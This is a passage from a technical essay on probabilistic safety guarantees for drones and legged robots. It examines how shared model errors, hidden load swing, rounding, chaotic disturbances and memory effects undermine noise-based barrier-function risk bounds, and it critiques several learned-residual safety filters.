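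### What a 1% risk can mean

Even if a calculation keeps the error fixed and gets the average right, its result can still be misread. In the 0.95 loop with the safety limit at 0.8, if the fixed error θ has a standard deviation of 0.0155 and the true noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, each plant settles around 20θ and then wanders by only about 0.003. Once the loop has settled, the probability that x is outside the limit is 1%.

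The 1% is the share of plausible plants that fail on practically every run, and almost no individual plant has a 1% risk. A plant with θ = 0.03 settles at 0.6, more than 60 standard deviations from the limit, and practically never violates it. A plant with θ = 0.045 moves toward 0.9, passes the limit at about step 43 and stays beyond it. If the engineer redraws θ at every step, x has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the limit is 16 standard deviations away, so the calculated risk falls from 1% to practically zero.

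Structural engineers face the same problem with buildings. *A Method for Probabilistic Analysis in Structural Dynamics* proposes to report "the epistemic probability of an aleatory probability", using wind-induced accelerations in a tall building as its example. For the loop above, such a report would give a 99% epistemic probability that the risk per run is practically zero and a 1% probability that it is practically 100%. An engineer who sees only the average risk of about 1% cannot distinguish this loop from a plant that violates its limit on one run in a hundred.

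If 1% of plausible plants always fail, measuring θ would show whether this plant is one of them. The engineer has to improve the controller or the machine if every run carries a fresh 1% risk, because measurement does not help in that case.

### A thousand runs with the same model error

The difference grows when many runs or vehicles share one error. Suppose a company certifies a delivery drone with a 1% risk per flight and makes 1,000 flights.

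| Source of the 1% | Expected accidents | Chance of no accidents | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh chance on every flight | 10 | 0.004% | 4 to 16 accidents |
| One model error shared by all flights | 10 | 99% | none, or all 1,000 |
| A separate fixed error in each of 100 drones, with 10 flights each | 10 | 37% | no drones fail, or one or two fail on every flight |

The average is the same in every row, but an insurer or a regulator would view the rows very differently. The company can expect a steady accident rate if the error is drawn anew each time. If the whole fleet shares one fixed error, there will most likely be no accidents, but otherwise the whole fleet will fail under the conditions where the model is wrong.

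*Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* describes reliability, in its usual frequency interpretation, as the proportion of systems that meet a requirement when many enter service with random loads, shapes and material properties. Manufacturing differences between drones fit this interpretation, but a term that the nominal model omits for every drone does not, because building more drones never produces a new draw of it. According to the book, it is therefore important that the input distributions used to calculate reliability contain only aleatory uncertainty.

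*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) calls uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it with more data or better models, and aleatory otherwise. It also warns that epistemic uncertainty can create dependence between events that an analyst would otherwise treat as independent. For example, suppose a second drone is sent as a backup to deliver a medicine, and each drone has a 1% risk of failing. If the failures are independent, both drones fail with a probability of 0.01%. If the risk comes from the same wrong model, both fail with a probability of 1%, so the backup does not reduce the risk.

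A safety proof must account for how long an uncertain quantity keeps its value and which steps, flights and vehicles share it. Whether the uncertainty can be reduced is therefore the wrong test. The friction in a sealed gearbox is the same at every step, but it may be impossible to measure, which would make it aleatory by this definition. Gusts would count as epistemic if a better sensor made them partly predictable, even though each gust is different.

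Even when noise is truly random, engineers estimate its distribution from data, and the error in that estimate is fixed but unknown. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, stress that randomness and lack of knowledge often coexist. Their example is the wind load on a building, which is random but has long-term statistics that must be estimated and become better known with more data. In the 0.95 loop with independent noise of 0.05, the chance of being outside the limit of 0.8 at a given step was about 6 in 10 million. An estimate of that noise level from 50 residuals is typically off by 10%. If the true level is 10% higher than the estimate, the risk is about ten times the calculated risk at every step, on every machine that uses the estimate.

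## Errors caused by hidden motion: a slung load and a walking robot

A parcel swinging under a drone pulls on it with a force that depends on the parcel's angle and speed. The resulting error changes over time, unlike the error from an unknown weight, but it isn't drawn afresh at each moment like noise. If the nominal model has no state for the parcel, the recorded residuals still look like random draws.

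### How a hidden swing imitates noise

*Payload Swing Estimation and Damping Without Payload Parameters for Multirotor UAVs* (2026) describes a load on a cable as a pendulum that generates periodic disturbances. In the simplest case, the residual is a pure oscillation:

h(k) = A cos(ωk + φ)

Here A is the size of the pull, ω sets its frequency, and the phase φ depends on how the swing began. Over many flights with unrelated phases, the residuals at any one drone state have mean zero and variance A²/2 . Yet any two successive residuals fix the next one:

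h(k+1) = 2cos(ω)h(k) − h(k−1)

The variance given the current state is therefore A²/2, while the variance given the past is zero.

In the earlier loop with a factor of 0.95 and a limit of 0.8, independent noise with a root mean square of 0.05 causes a violation within 100 steps in fewer than 6 of 100,000 runs. A swing with the same root mean square and a period of 100 steps moves x back and forth with an amplitude of 0.89, so every run that starts at x = 0 violates the limit within 100 steps. The loop amplifies this swing by a factor of 12.6, compared with 3.2 for independent noise and 20 for a constant bias.

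Faster hidden motion does less harm because its pulls in opposite directions soon cancel. In a loop with factor a, a swing of frequency ω does more harm than independent noise of the same variance if cos ω is greater than a. For a = 0.95, this is true of any swing with a period longer than about 20 steps.

The apparent distribution of the errors also depends on how the drone has flown. Suppose a heavy drone carrying a small parcel on a 1-metre cable stops instantly. If the drone was flying at 0.5 m/s, the parcel swings out to about 9 degrees. If it was flying at 2 m/s, the parcel reaches 37 degrees, and its sideways pull has more than ten times the variance. The drone's position and velocity just after the stop can be identical in both cases. A careful pilot will mostly record small swings, but a safety controller that brakes hard near a wall will cause large ones.

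### A learned distribution for a drone's residuals

In *Generative Modeling of Residuals for Real-Time Risk-Sensitive Safety*, Cosner, Sadalski and colleagues flew a drone with a slung load. They learned the distribution of the residual at each state with a *conditional variational autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks. It combines the state with a random vector z and returns a mean and covariance for the residual. Many draws of z give a mixture of Gaussians. The mixture's mean is the average of their means, and its covariance is the average of their covariances plus the covariance of the means.

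The paper describes z as unobserved information, such as higher-order dynamics or time delays. In flight, the controller drew 200 new values of z for each estimate, 100 times a second, so the values did not persist from one estimate to the next as a real hidden state would.

The safety condition uses a function h that is positive or zero at safe states, negative at unsafe ones, and never greater than M. If the expected value of h after one step is at least αh(x), for some α between 0 and 1, then the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps is at most

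1 − (h(x(0))/M) α^K

To apply the condition in flight, the controller adds the learned mean to the predicted next state, evaluates h there, and subtracts a margin proportional to the learned variance and the curvature of h. The result must be at least αh(x). The controller picks the command that satisfies this with the smallest change from the command it would otherwise have sent.

The bound comes from the earlier study of a four-legged robot by Cosner and colleagues. Its proof replaces the whole past with the current state, which is not valid for a swinging load. For example, in the 0.95 loop with h = M − x² and the swing described above, the margin for variance at x = 0.5 allows an extra 0.0025 in x², but the pull at its outward peak adds 0.072.

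### The simulated drone and the 82% bound

The simulation in the 2024 conference paper contained no hidden motion. At every step, Cosner, Sadalski and colleagues drew a new zero-mean Gaussian residual, whose variance was 51 times as large at the ground as high above it. They trained the network on 20 two-second drops from 1 metre, then ran each of five controllers 100 times for two seconds, at 333 steps per second. The theorem's bound on the probability of a violation was 82%.

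| Controller | Mean residual it assumes | Margin for noise | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier | zero | none | 56% |
| Plain regression network | learned at each state | none | 69% |
| One distribution for all states | constant | constant | 0% |
| Exact noise distribution | exact | exact | 32% |
| Learned distribution | learned at each state | learned at each state | 11% |

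All five rates are below 82%, including those of the two controllers that ignore the noise and so are not covered by the theorem's guarantee. A measured rate below the bound is therefore not evidence that a controller satisfies the theorem's condition. Most of the bound comes from α, which was 0.9975. Over 666 steps, α^K falls to 0.19, so the bound is at least 81% wherever the drone starts and however little noise there is. For a ten-second flight, it would be at least 99.97%.

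The learned distribution led to fewer violations than the exact one, probably because the network overestimated the noise and so kept the drone further from the ground. The regression network did worst. The true mean was zero everywhere, so any nonzero mean it learned came from chance patterns in the training data.

### The drop test

The first hardware test was a drop from a hover at about 2 metres. The nominal controller commanded nothing, so only the barrier condition could stop the fall. The training data came from about two minutes of flight by a human pilot. Over at least 50 trials per controller, the drone became unsafe almost immediately with the standard barrier because of unmodeled dynamics, while the other three controllers tested kept it safe. The regression network and the learned distribution behaved almost identically.

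Cosner, Sadalski and colleagues attribute this to the residual's low variance, and conclude that simple regression suits deterministic, low-variance disturbances. In this test, correcting the mean was enough, and the learned spread made no visible difference.

The test also does not strictly satisfy the paper's assumption that the residual is independent of the input. According to the paper, stopping the fall requires an accurate thrust estimate, and a thrust error changes with the command. The correction still worked, but a new controller could use a different thrust at the same state, which would change the residual.

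### Fourteen flights with a slung load

For the second hardware test, the team hung a 0.55 kg load under the drone and left it out of the model. They adjusted the barrier to keep the load off the ground and set α to 0.995. The load sometimes swung out to nearly 90 degrees. Neither controller in the comparison received the load's position or velocity. The paper states that the disturbances "appear to be random" because they are large and depend on previously visited states. This accurately describes hidden motion, but the theorem assumes the same disturbances are random draws given the current state.

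The regression network's controller had safety failures, while the controller with the learned distribution had none. The paper shows these results as an average over 14 trajectories with a band of one standard deviation. This is good evidence that a safety margin helps when a load is swinging, but weaker evidence for the learned distribution itself, because the team did not fly the constant-margin controller, which had no violations in simulation.

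The probability of a violation depends on the lowest value of h in each flight, so an average of h over several flights gives little information about it. If 13 flights have a lowest value of 0.5 and one has −0.5, the average of these lowest values is still 0.43, well above zero.

Even if all 14 flights used the successful controller and were independent, 14 successes rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above 19%. Showing at the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 flights without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes almost 3,000. If the load hung nearly still at each release, the flights also covered only a small part of its possible motion, and more flights of the same kind would not test a release in mid-swing.

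The theorem gives only a weak guarantee here. The optimisation ran at 300 Hz, so with an α of 0.995 the upper bound on the probability of failure is at least 78% after one second. Fourteen successful flights are consistent with that bound, but they would also be consistent with a much stronger claim or with a wrong noise model.

### A safety filter for a humanoid robot

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, applied a similar method to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.32 metres tall with 23 motorised joints. A walking controller turns velocity commands into joint motion, and a safety filter changes the commands when the robot gets close to an obstacle. The filter's model has three states, two for the robot's position on the floor and one for its heading. It predicts that the robot will move exactly as commanded, so the residual contains the effects of every joint, foot contact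 and delay.

The main difference from the drone study is that the network receives the last four states and commands instead of only the current state. Yang and colleagues chose this window to capture temporal effects such as time delays, and found that it greatly improved the model's accuracy. They recorded about six minutes of obstacle-free walking with each of two controllers, the manufacturer's and one they had trained by reinforcement learning.

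For the probability bound they used a theorem from Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*. It requires the same condition on the expected value of h, plus two limits. Given the past, the variance of the next h must be at most σ², and h must never fall more than δ below its expected value in one step. With q = α^K h(x(0))/δ and V = Kσ²/δ², the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps is at most

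e^q (V/(q + V))^(q+V)

Suppose h is a distance, α^K h(x(0)) is 1 metre, δ is 10 cm and K is 100. With σ = 5 cm the bound is 17%, and with σ = 2 cm it is 0.05%. An error in the variance therefore changes the certified probability a great deal. SHIELD takes σ from the largest variance in the recorded data and δ from the length of the robot's steps. Given a permitted risk, the filter solves the formula for the α that achieves it.

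### Tests in simulation and on the robot

The disturbance in the simulation was again truly random, drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution with mean zero and clipped tails. It acted on a point moving at 0.5 m/s among randomly placed obstacles. Over 100 trials of 2,000 steps, the point traveled further when the permitted risk was higher, and the measured failure rate stayed well below the permitted rate.

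However, the two rates measure different things. Yang and colleagues counted the fraction of time steps at which the point was unsafe, while the theorem bounds the chance of at least one violation in a 10-step window. If the point is unsafe at every tenth step, the measured rate is 10%, but every window contains a violation.

The paper extends the guarantee beyond one window by adding up the risks of successive windows. A trial of 2,000 steps has 200 windows, so a permitted risk of 1% per window adds up to 200%, which guarantees nothing. Keeping the total at 1% requires limiting the risk to 0.005% per window.

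The learned correction noticeably improved how well the real robot followed velocity commands. In tests with fixed obstacles, a standard barrier filter either let the robot collide or made it take almost twice as long to reach the goal, whereas SHIELD got it past the obstacles without contact. Outdoors, an operator steered the robot straight at people, or left it standing while people approached, and SHIELD kept it clear of them. These results show that SHIELD is a useful safety filter, but the paper describes them qualitatively and gives no failure counts, so they cannot confirm any particular probability.

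### What SHIELD's theorem conditions on

Yang and colleagues first describe the full robot by a deterministic equation:

s(k+1) = Φ(s(k), a(k))

The full state s includes position, heading, and joint angles and velocities, and a is the joint-level command. The paper describes the residual as random, with a distribution that depends on the full history of states and joint commands, and uses that same history as the past in the theorem.

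The history up to step k contains s(k) and a(k), and Φ maps these to s(k+1). The history therefore determines the next position, the residual and the next value of h exactly, so their variance given the history is zero. This conclusion follows from Yang and colleagues' equations, but they do not draw it.

With zero variance, the theorem's bound is also zero, and its condition becomes deterministic: the actual next h must be at least α times the present h. A filter that met this condition would guarantee the robot's safety. SHIELD's filter cannot check it, because the network does not receive the joint angles. The network estimates an average over all the body configurations that fit the last four positions and commands, and the robot is in only one of them. Under this reading, the theorem uses neither the estimated variance nor the permitted risk.

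Randomness in the walking controller does not solve the problem. If the controller chooses joint commands partly by chance, the history contains the commands it chose. The trained controller's internal memory is another hidden state, but it has no further effect on the next step once a(k) is known. Real motors and floors add some noise that Φ omits. If the equation included a noise term, the theorem would apply to that noise, whose variance may be much smaller than that of the recorded residuals.

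The theorem in *Bounding Stochastic Safety* is sound. It assumes that the history up to step k does not include the disturbance at step k, which becomes known only afterwards. The paper's test, 5,000 simulated trials of a two-legged robot, satisfies this assumption because each footstep gets a new random disturbance. The theorem also holds if the noise distribution changes, as long as the conditions on the mean, the variance and the largest drop are still met. The difficulty arises only when the history includes everything that causes the residual.

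### Letting chance come from the hidden starting state

Leaving the hidden states out of the history can repair the proof. The history at step k then contains only what the filter has observed, namely positions, headings and velocity commands up to that step. The initial hidden state, such as the robot's joint angles and stride phase or a slung load's angle and speed, is drawn once from some distribution. Even if the motion that follows is completely deterministic, different initial hidden states can produce the same history but different next steps, so the next value of h is random given the history.

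The theorem then works as before, because its proof accepts any record that only grows and that includes the values of h. The three requirements become:

- The expected next h, given the record, is at least αh(x(k)).
- The variance of the next h, given the record, is at most σ².
- The next h is never more than δ below that expected value.

The probability now refers to the hidden starting state. A risk of 1% means that up to 1% of hidden starting states lead to a violation, and repeating a run from exactly the same one would give the same outcome.

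This repair makes the first requirement much harder to meet. In the pure swing described above, two residuals are enough to determine all future motion. From then on, the variance given the record is zero, and the expected pull is sometimes as large as A and toward the edge. A distribution that always has mean zero and variance A²/2 is therefore wrong from the third step onward, even if it was right at take-off.

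A window of the last four states helps, but the proof needs a record that keeps old entries as it adds new ones, and a window drops them. A condition that holds on average across all records ending in the same window can fail for some of those records. The window is enough only if older observations would not change the prediction. At the filter's rate of 100 Hz, four positions would span 0.03 seconds, so with sensor noise it is hard to detect a slow swing from them.

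SHIELD's network updates its mean and covariance only about every 1.2 seconds (0.83 Hz), while the filter corrects the command 100 times a second, so each estimate is used for about 120 corrections. A load with a two-second period reverses its pull within one second, so an estimate that was initially right can have the wrong sign before the next update.

### The controller that produces the data

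The learned distribution must also be correct for the final controller. If it were based on the entire observed record, it would not depend on who chose the commands, provided they chose them using only that record. A human pilot who can see the load breaks this condition, because the pilot's commands carry information about the swing. A distribution based only on the current state or a short window depends on the controller even when the condition holds, because the controller affects which hidden motions occur with which windows.

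SHIELD's data come from walking without obstacles, where the filter does not need to intervene. Near an obstacle, the filter brakes or turns the robot, and the body's response to these changes is the hidden motion that matters most for a collision. The network also receives the unfiltered commands, which avoids a circular calculation but means that its inputs differ from the commands the robot is following during an intervention.

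*Tilt-Rotor Quadcopter with Learned Residual Control and Mode-Dependent State Estimation* (2026) acknowledges a similar gap. All the training data came from flights without the learned correction, so the network had no data from states visited under its own control. The correction still reduced the drone's steady position error by 43.9% in a wind of 1.5 m/s, and by 47.9% at 3.9 m/s, which is 30% beyond the strongest wind in training. The paper names *DAgger* as the standard remedy for this gap. DAgger runs the learned controller, collects new data and trains again. The next planned steps are retraining with DAgger and testing in gusts and turbulence.

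Kaufmann and colleagues repeated the measurement with their racing drone, Swift. They recorded residuals under one controller, trained a second on them, flew it, and recorded its residuals to train a third. In simulation, the second and third controllers differed by only 0.09 metres on average in their distance from the gate centres and by 0.02 seconds in lap time. The residuals seem to have transferred well between these controllers, which flew the same track in a similar way. A safety filter that intervenes only near obstacles changes the behavior more abruptly.

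### How deterministic measured residuals are

Earlier flight tests suggest that much of the residual becomes predictable once a model receives the right inputs. In the Neural Lander tests of 2018, Shi and colleagues used a neural network that took height, velocity, attitude and motor commands as inputs, and they also tried simpler corrections. A constant force caused a significant error at take-off, and a linear function reduced the height error but was not enough to land the drone. The forces were therefore neither constant nor proportional to the state.

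In another test by Shi and colleagues, the hidden variable was horizontal position. The drone flew an ellipse that passed partly over a table, where the ground effect appears and disappears at the table's edge. At a given height above the floor, the force depends on whether the table is underneath, so a model without horizontal position would have two different forces for the same input. Shi and colleagues recorded new data near the table and added horizontal position to the inputs. The height error was 0.027 metres, compared with 0.153 metres for a controller without the learned force. Their proof assumes a worst-case bound on the remaining error in the learned force instead of a noise distribution.

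In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues modeled Swift's two kinds of residual differently. They had found the dynamics residuals to be largely deterministic, and estimated them by averaging the five recorded cases most similar in state and thrust. About 50 seconds of flight gave them 800 to 1,000 samples. They had found the perception errors to be stochastic, and used Gaussian processes to sample whole error curves that were consistent over time, rather than drawing an independent error at every step. Their simulator also included the battery voltage, which affects how fast the motors turn for a given command and would otherwise have been another hidden state.

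*Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) again learns the residual as a deterministic function, this time of position, velocity, attitude and command. It retrains this function during flight on a moving window of recent data to follow slow changes such as battery depletion and wear. The drone's peak speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 m/s within about 100 seconds of flight. *SkyJEPA* (2026) gives its model a history of states and actions to account for effects that a single state does not fully capture, including actuator delay and drag.

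None of these studies measured how much of the residual would remain unpredictable given the full past. Good flight performance doesn't require knowing this amount, but a safety proof does, because only the unpredictable part can serve as its noise. The amount also varies between machines. In the drone tests with the generative model, the current state was enough to predict the residual during the drop, but not when a load hung from a cable.

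For slung loads, engineers can often estimate the hidden motion directly. Cameras and angle sensors can measure the swing, but they take up payload capacity and work less reliably outdoors. *Sensorless State Estimation and Control for Agile Cable-Suspended Payload Transport by Quadrotors* (2026) avoids extra sensors by combining a model of the load with the drone's motion sensor and state estimate. In tests at up to 2 m/s, a predictive controller that used this estimate of the load's state reduced the swing and followed its path better than one without it, so the information already on board was enough to predict much of the load's pull.

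## When a deterministic error does behave like noise

Unlike the pull of a swinging parcel, which builds up, some deterministic errors change so quickly and irregularly that their averages match those of random noise. Engineers have successfully modeled such errors as noise for decades, with rounding error the best-known example.

### Rounding error

A digital controller reads the plant's state through a converter that rounds each measurement to the nearest multiple of a step Δ. The measurement determines the rounding error, so a reading of 3.3 steps always becomes 3, with an error of −0.3 steps. But engineers usually model the error as noise that is uniform between −Δ/2 and Δ/2 and independent of the measurement and of earlier errors. This noise has mean zero and variance Δ²/12, so its standard deviation is about 0.29 steps.

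Widrow, Kollár and Liu (1996), in *Statistical Theory of Quantization*, explain when this model is right. They find the distribution of the error by cutting the probability density of the measurement into strips one step wide, centred on the rounding levels, and adding the strips together. If the measurement's density is smooth and spreads over several steps, the slopes of different strips cancel, so the sum is nearly flat and the error is nearly uniform.

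Widrow's exact conditions concern the *characteristic function*, the Fourier transform of the measurement's density, which shows how much fine detail the density contains. If this function is zero beyond a frequency just below 2π/Δ, the error is exactly uniform and uncorrelated with the measurement. The mean, variance and all higher moments of the rounded measurement then equal those of the measurement plus independent uniform noise. Practical signals meet the condition only approximately, but a Gaussian comes very close if its standard deviation is at least one step, the rule of thumb Widrow and colleagues give. At one step, the error's density is flat to within about 5 parts in a billion. At half a step it varies by 1.4% around its average, and at a quarter of a step by 58%.

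Errors at different times must also be unrelated, which is harder in a closed loop because successive measurements are similar. Widrow and colleagues state that for a Gaussian signal with a standard deviation of one step, measurements correlated at 99% have errors correlated at only 1%. The formula for Gaussian signals instead gives 44%, and gives about 1% when the measurements are correlated at 90%. With a standard deviation of ten steps, the correlation between errors is negligible even when the measurements are correlated at 99%.

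Although each rounding error in a feedback loop affects later measurements, Widrow and colleagues allow engineers to replace the rounding with independent noise "for purposes of moment calculation". The textbook chapter *Roundoff Noise in Digital Feedback Control Systems* reports that this substitution almost always works, but fails when the signals span too few rounding steps. A good controller can cause this failure, because the measurement hardly changes once the plant has settled at its target.

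### A loop that stops at 9

The familiar loop with a factor of 0.95 shows the failure if its state can only be a whole number:

x(k+1) = round(0.95x(k))

The noise model gives x a mean of zero and a long-run variance of (1/12)/0.0975, or 0.85, so its standard deviation is about 0.92. But 0.95 × 9 is 8.55, which rounds to 9, so a loop that reaches 9 stays there. The same is true of every whole number from −9 to 9. From any higher start, x falls until it stops at 9, or at 10 if 9.5 rounds up.

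At 9, the rounding error is 0.45 at every step, a constant bias that exactly offsets the controller's 5% pull. Under the noise model, 9 is almost ten standard deviations from the centre, and a Gaussian variable would be that far out with a probability of about 2 in 10²².

Rounding can also cause steady oscillations. In an example from *Roundoff Noise in IIR Digital Filters*, an 8-bit filter with a constant input oscillates by about 0.031 in each direction. This is eight times the largest single rounding error and about four times the standard deviation that the noise model predicts.

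Real noise can prevent such failures. Suppose the loop is x(k+1) = round(0.95x(k) + w(k)), where w is independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one step. The noise spreads out the number to be rounded enough that the average rounding error is less than a billionth of a step for every x. This holds given the entire past, as a barrier proof requires, so with a quadratic barrier the engineer can account for rounding by adding 1/12 to the noise variance. If the standard deviation of w is only a quarter of a step, the average rounding error reaches 0.09 steps at some states.

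### Dither

If the natural noise is too small, engineers can add their own, called *dither*. In *Quantization and Dither*, Lipshitz, Wannamaker and Vanderkooy (1992) write that the classical noise model "fails catastrophically" for small or simple signals, and analyse two ways of using dither to correct this.

With *subtractive dither*, the system draws a random number d uniformly between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, adds it to the measurement, rounds the sum and then subtracts d. For any fixed measurement, the sum is equally likely to lie anywhere in an interval one step long, so its rounding error is uniform. Subtracting d leaves only this rounding error, so the total error is uniform and independent of the measurement. If the draws of d are independent, so are the errors at different times. Other distributions of d also work if their characteristic function is zero at every nonzero multiple of 2π/Δ,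 which is *Schuchman's condition*. The loop above becomes x(k+1) = round(0.95x(k) + d(k)) − d(k), and the predicted standard deviation of 0.92 is then correct.

Subtracting d is impractical if the part of the system that receives the rounded signal does not know d. If d stays in the signal, no distribution of d makes the total error fully independent of the measurement. As the chapter *Dither* shows, uniform dither makes the average error zero, but its variance ranges from zero at a rounding level to Δ²/4 halfway between two levels. Using the sum of two independent uniform draws, which has a triangular distribution, keeps the error variance at Δ²/4 for every measurement.

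That is enough for a proof with the barrier x², which uses only the mean and variance of the error. A proof with x⁴ needs the first four moments of the error to be independent of the state. This requires the sum of four uniform draws, which raises the variance of the total error to 5Δ²/12.

### Fast chaotic hidden motion

Hidden motion in the plant can have a similar effect to dither if it is fast and *chaotic*, meaning that it is deterministic but small differences in its starting point grow rapidly. Melbourne and Stuart (2011), in *A Note on Diffusion Limits of Chaotic Skew Product Flows*, proved that a slow variable driven by such motion behaves more and more like the solution of a *stochastic differential equation*, an equation with a random term, as the gap between the two time scales widens. Gottwald and Melbourne (2013), in *Homogenization for Deterministic Maps and Multiplicative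 Noise*, extended the result to discrete steps:

x(k+1) = x(k) + εf₀(y(k)) + ε²f(x(k), y(k))  →  dX = F(X)dt + σdW

Here x is the slow variable, y is the fast one, and ε is a small number that sets the separation between them. One unit of time t corresponds to 1/ε² steps. F is the average of f over the fast motion, W is Brownian motion, and σ is the strength of the noise. The only randomness on the left is in the starting point of y. The theorems have several requirements:

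- The time scales must be well separated, so that y goes through its typical motion many times before x changes much.
- The pushes f₀(y) must average to zero. Otherwise they add up to a displacement of order 1/ε over 1/ε² steps, instead of order 1.
- The pushes must lose their correlation quickly enough for their sum to follow a central limit theorem along the whole path. In discrete time, it is usually enough that the correlations over all time lags have a finite sum. Melbourne and Stuart do not need a specific rate of decay for their continuous-time result, which covers the Lorenz equations, a classic chaotic system.
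- The slow variable must not influence the fast one.

The last requirement is a problem for closed loops because motor commands can change the vibration or airflow that an engineer wants to treat as noise. A slung load fails the first and third requirements because it swings slowly and regularly.

Even when the limit applies, the variance of a single push is generally the wrong noise level. Gottwald and Melbourne give the correct one as

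σ² = E[f₀(y(0))²] + 2(E[f₀(y(1))f₀(y(0))] + E[f₀(y(2))f₀(y(0))] + …)

For example, let y(k+1) be the fractional part of 2y(k), and let the push be y − ½. One push has a variance of 1/12, and the correlation halves with each step, so σ² is 1/4, three times as large. If errors of this kind have a root mean square of 0.05 in the 0.95 loop, x has a standard deviation of 0.27, compared with 0.16 for independent errors of the same size. The limit of 0.8 is then three standard deviations away rather than five, which raises a Gaussian estimate of the risk at a single step from 6 in 10 million to 3 in 1,000.

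If the strength of the push depends on x, correlation between pushes also changes the average motion. Suppose each push is εx(y − ½), and the controller contributes −0.05ε²x. With independent pushes, the average of x shrinks at a rate of 0.05 per unit of t. With pushes from the doubling rule above, the average grows at 0.033, because successive pushes tend to have the same sign and compound.

The noise need not be Gaussian either. The fast motion can be too weakly chaotic for the central limit theorem to hold, for example when it stays near one state for long periods. In that case, Gottwald and Melbourne obtain a limit driven by a *stable Lévy process*. This process has sudden jumps and infinite variance, so Gaussian noise cannot represent it, whatever variance is chosen.

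### The memory that remains

The fast–slow theorems exclude any influence of x on the hidden variable. The *Mori–Zwanzig formalism*, a method from statistical physics for removing variables from a model, shows what happens when there is such an influence. In a small example, x is the state in the nominal model and y is hidden:

x(k+1) = 0.95x(k) + 0.1y(k)

y(k+1) = 0.1x(k) + 0.9y(k)

Solving the second equation for y and substituting the result into the first gives

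x(k+1) = 0.95x(k) + 0.01[x(k−1) + 0.9x(k−2) + 0.81x(k−3) + …] + 0.1 × 0.9^k y(0)

The first term depends on the present state, and the second, called the *memory term*, depends on past states. The third contains only the hidden variable's starting value. *Model Reduction with Memory and the Machine Learning of Dynamical Systems* (2018) carries out the same elimination in continuous time and treats the third term as noise. That term's randomness comes from a single draw, as in stochastic embedding.

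If an engineer keeps only the first and third terms, the loop is stable and its disturbance fades by 10% per step, but in the full system deviations grow by about 2.8% per step. When x changes slowly, the past states in the memory term add up to roughly 0.1x, twice the controller's pull of 0.05x. In Ljung's division of model errors, the memory term is an error caused by the input, because it is the hidden variable's response to the closed loop's past behavior.

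The memory does less harm when the hidden variable is faster. Replacing 0.9 with 0.1 in the second equation reduces the total memory effect to about 0.011x, and deviations then shrink by about 4% per step. Almost all of this effect comes from the most recent states, so the engineer can approximate it by slightly adjusting the factor 0.95. *Multi-level Dynamical Systems* (2012) describes the general case, in which a large difference in time scales makes the noise white and the memory negligible. *Machine learning memory kernels as closure for non-Markovian stochastic processes* (2019) states that representing the third term as a random process requires either such a difference or weak coupling between the variables.

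The same three terms appear in nonlinear systems but are usually much harder to calculate. *Problem reduction, renormalization, and memory* stresses that memory and noise follow directly from the original equations, and that the weights in the memory term depend on the correlations of the noise. So if the noise stays correlated for a long time, the memory may be long too. For partially observed linear systems, *Partial Observation of Linear Systems with the Mori-Zwanzig Formalism* (2026) derives all the terms explicitly.

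According to *Renormalized Reduced Order Models with Memory for Long Time Prediction* (2017), any reduced model must either approximate the memory term or give a convincing argument that it is negligible. The paper's simulations were inaccurate without the memory term even where it was very small, so small size alone doesn't justify leaving it out. A proof that puts the whole residual into w(k) also puts the memory term there, usually without any justification.

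### Typical behaviour and rare events

Noise models for deterministic errors are mainly useful for predicting typical behaviour. In *Rough Amplitude Quantization by Nyquist Sampling*, Widrow (1956) recommended the statistical approach to rounding because it gives "average results", which are often adequate for design, but a safety certificate concerns events that may happen once in a million runs. *Roundoff Noise in Digital Feedback Control Systems* includes a control system in which rounding produces output noise with a predicted standard deviation of 4.4 millivolts and a worst case of 63 millivolts, or about 14 standard deviations. The chapter describes a Gaussian as a close approximation over several standard deviations, which is not far enough to establish a very small probability.

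The fast–slow theorems have a similar gap. They prove *convergence in distribution*, which means, roughly, that the probability of a given event approaches its value in the limiting equation as ε goes to zero. A real machine has a fixed ε, and the theorems do not bound the difference between the two probabilities at that ε. Melbourne and Stuart's 2015 correction removed an assumption about large deviations because the proof did not need it.

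A chaotic error in the 0.95 loop shows how large the difference can be:

e(k) = 0.0707 cos(2^k θ)

The starting angle θ is uniformly random between 0 and π, and each error determines the next one exactly. The errors have mean zero, a root mean square of 0.05 and no correlation at any time lag, so they would pass a whiteness test. If they were independent Gaussian noise, the chance of x going from 0 to above 0.8 within 17 steps would be at most about 1 in 10 million. But if θ is below 0.00001, the first 17 errors are all positive, most of them are close to 0.07, and x passes 0.8 at step 17. Such a start has a probability of about 3 in a million, at least 30 times the Gaussian figure.

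A known rate of convergence may not be enough either. If n independent errors each equal +1 or −1 with equal probability, the distribution of their sum differs from a Gaussian by up to about 0.4/√n. Reducing this to one in a million takes 160 billion steps, or about ten years at 500 steps per second. The difference is much smaller in the tails, but a bound on the largest difference cannot show that.

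A certificate needs a bound that applies directly to rare events and to a finite number of steps. *Hoeffding's inequality* is a classic example. If S is a sum of independent terms with mean zero, and the i-th term is never larger than cᵢ in size, then

P(|S| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2(c₁² + c₂² + …)))

This works for the doubling rule because the binary digits of a uniformly random y(0) are independent coin flips. Every later error is a weighted sum of those digits, and so is the state of the 0.95 loop. For errors with a root mean square of 0.05, the inequality bounds the chance of |x| reaching 0.8 at any given step by 2.4%, eight times the Gaussian estimate of 0.3%. For a root mean square of 0.03, the bound is about 9 in a million.

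The calculation requires an exact description of the fast motion, which nobody has for the air around a drone. An engineer who had one could include the motion in the nominal model, at least if the drone's sensors could track it.

Rounding is easier because its error can never exceed half a step. *Roundoff Noise in Digital Feedback Control Systems* also describes the *Bertram bound*, which adds up the worst possible effects of all past rounding errors. For the loop that stops at 9, this gives 0.5 × 20 = 10, which covers the actual error. A 12-bit height sensor with a range of 4 metres has a step of about 1 mm, so in a 0.95 loop its rounding can move the drone by at most about 1 cm. If the safe set extends a metre in each direction, the proof can subtract that centimetre and leave rounding out of the noise.

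## Proofs that bound model error separately from noise

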